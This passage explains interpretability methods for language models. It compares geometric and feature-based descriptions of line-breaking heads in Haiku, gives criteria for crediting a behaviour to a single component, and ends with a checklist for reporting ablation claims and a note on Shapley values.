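Another option is to describe the shape that the small parts form together instead of dividing the credit among them. Gurnee and colleagues argue that breaking a model into features can give a description that is true but needlessly complicated, a problem they call a "complexity tax". If ten features represent the character count and ten represent the line width, a full account of one boundary head could involve 100 interactions between pairs of features. The geometric account replaces them with a single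 rotation, whose angle gives the head's offset. This simplification is especially useful if a sparse autoencoder created some of the divisions.

But researchers have to know which quantity to measure. They can easily average a model's activations at each character count, but something like the tone of an argument has no obvious scale. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the approach takes a lot of research time and may have limited scope. They first tried to understand line breaking with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. Some of their probes were for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a blend of position and line width. They found the right quantities only after looking at the features.

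A geometric description also leaves out information that matters for repairing or protecting a network. Researchers can change the count if they know that it lies on a curve in six dimensions, but to predict what happens when one counting head fails, they also need to know which head writes which stretch of the curve. The two descriptions are most useful together, since researchers can then explain both what the group represents and how the network builds it from its parts.

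### When is one part enough?

It is reasonable to credit a behaviour to one part if removing that part has a large effect on the behaviour, the effect is similar whether or not the other candidates are working, and both results hold on new inputs. Removing the part should also do much less harm to other behaviours. The important expert in Mixtral's first layer fails this last condition because it contributed heavily to arithmetic, identifying languages and recalling facts, so it can't be credited with any one of these abilities.

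A behaviour should be credited only to the whole group of detectors when it depends on a combination that no single detector can supply. For example, each of Haiku's boundary heads leaves some distances ambiguous, so no single head can determine how many characters remain in a line. A detector can still have a specific role within the group. The detector for odd answers doesn't add 36 and 59 by itself, but it helps by separating the correct answer, 95, from 90.

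Sometimes a part affects an intermediate result but has little measurable effect on the final answer. Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. An earlier analysis had found a feature for "the next item in a sequence" but no inputs to it, because the analysis kept only parts that affected the final answer. When Mueller measured effects on the feature itself, Mueller found a chain of earlier features, from detectors of particular numbers to detectors of increasing sequences.

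A claim about a part should therefore report:

- the behaviour or intermediate result, the range of inputs, and the measure (such as accuracy, probability or logit margin)
- what replaced the part's normal activity, and whether later parts were free to compensate
- the effect of removing the part alone, and together with its likely partners
- how much the same removal harmed other behaviours
- whether the part's role carried over to other prompts, compared with control transfers.

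Calculating exact Shapley values for Haiku's three boundary heads would take fairly little work. The heads can be removed in only seven combinations, so it would be enough to measure the error for each combination and for the intact model at each number of characters remaining.
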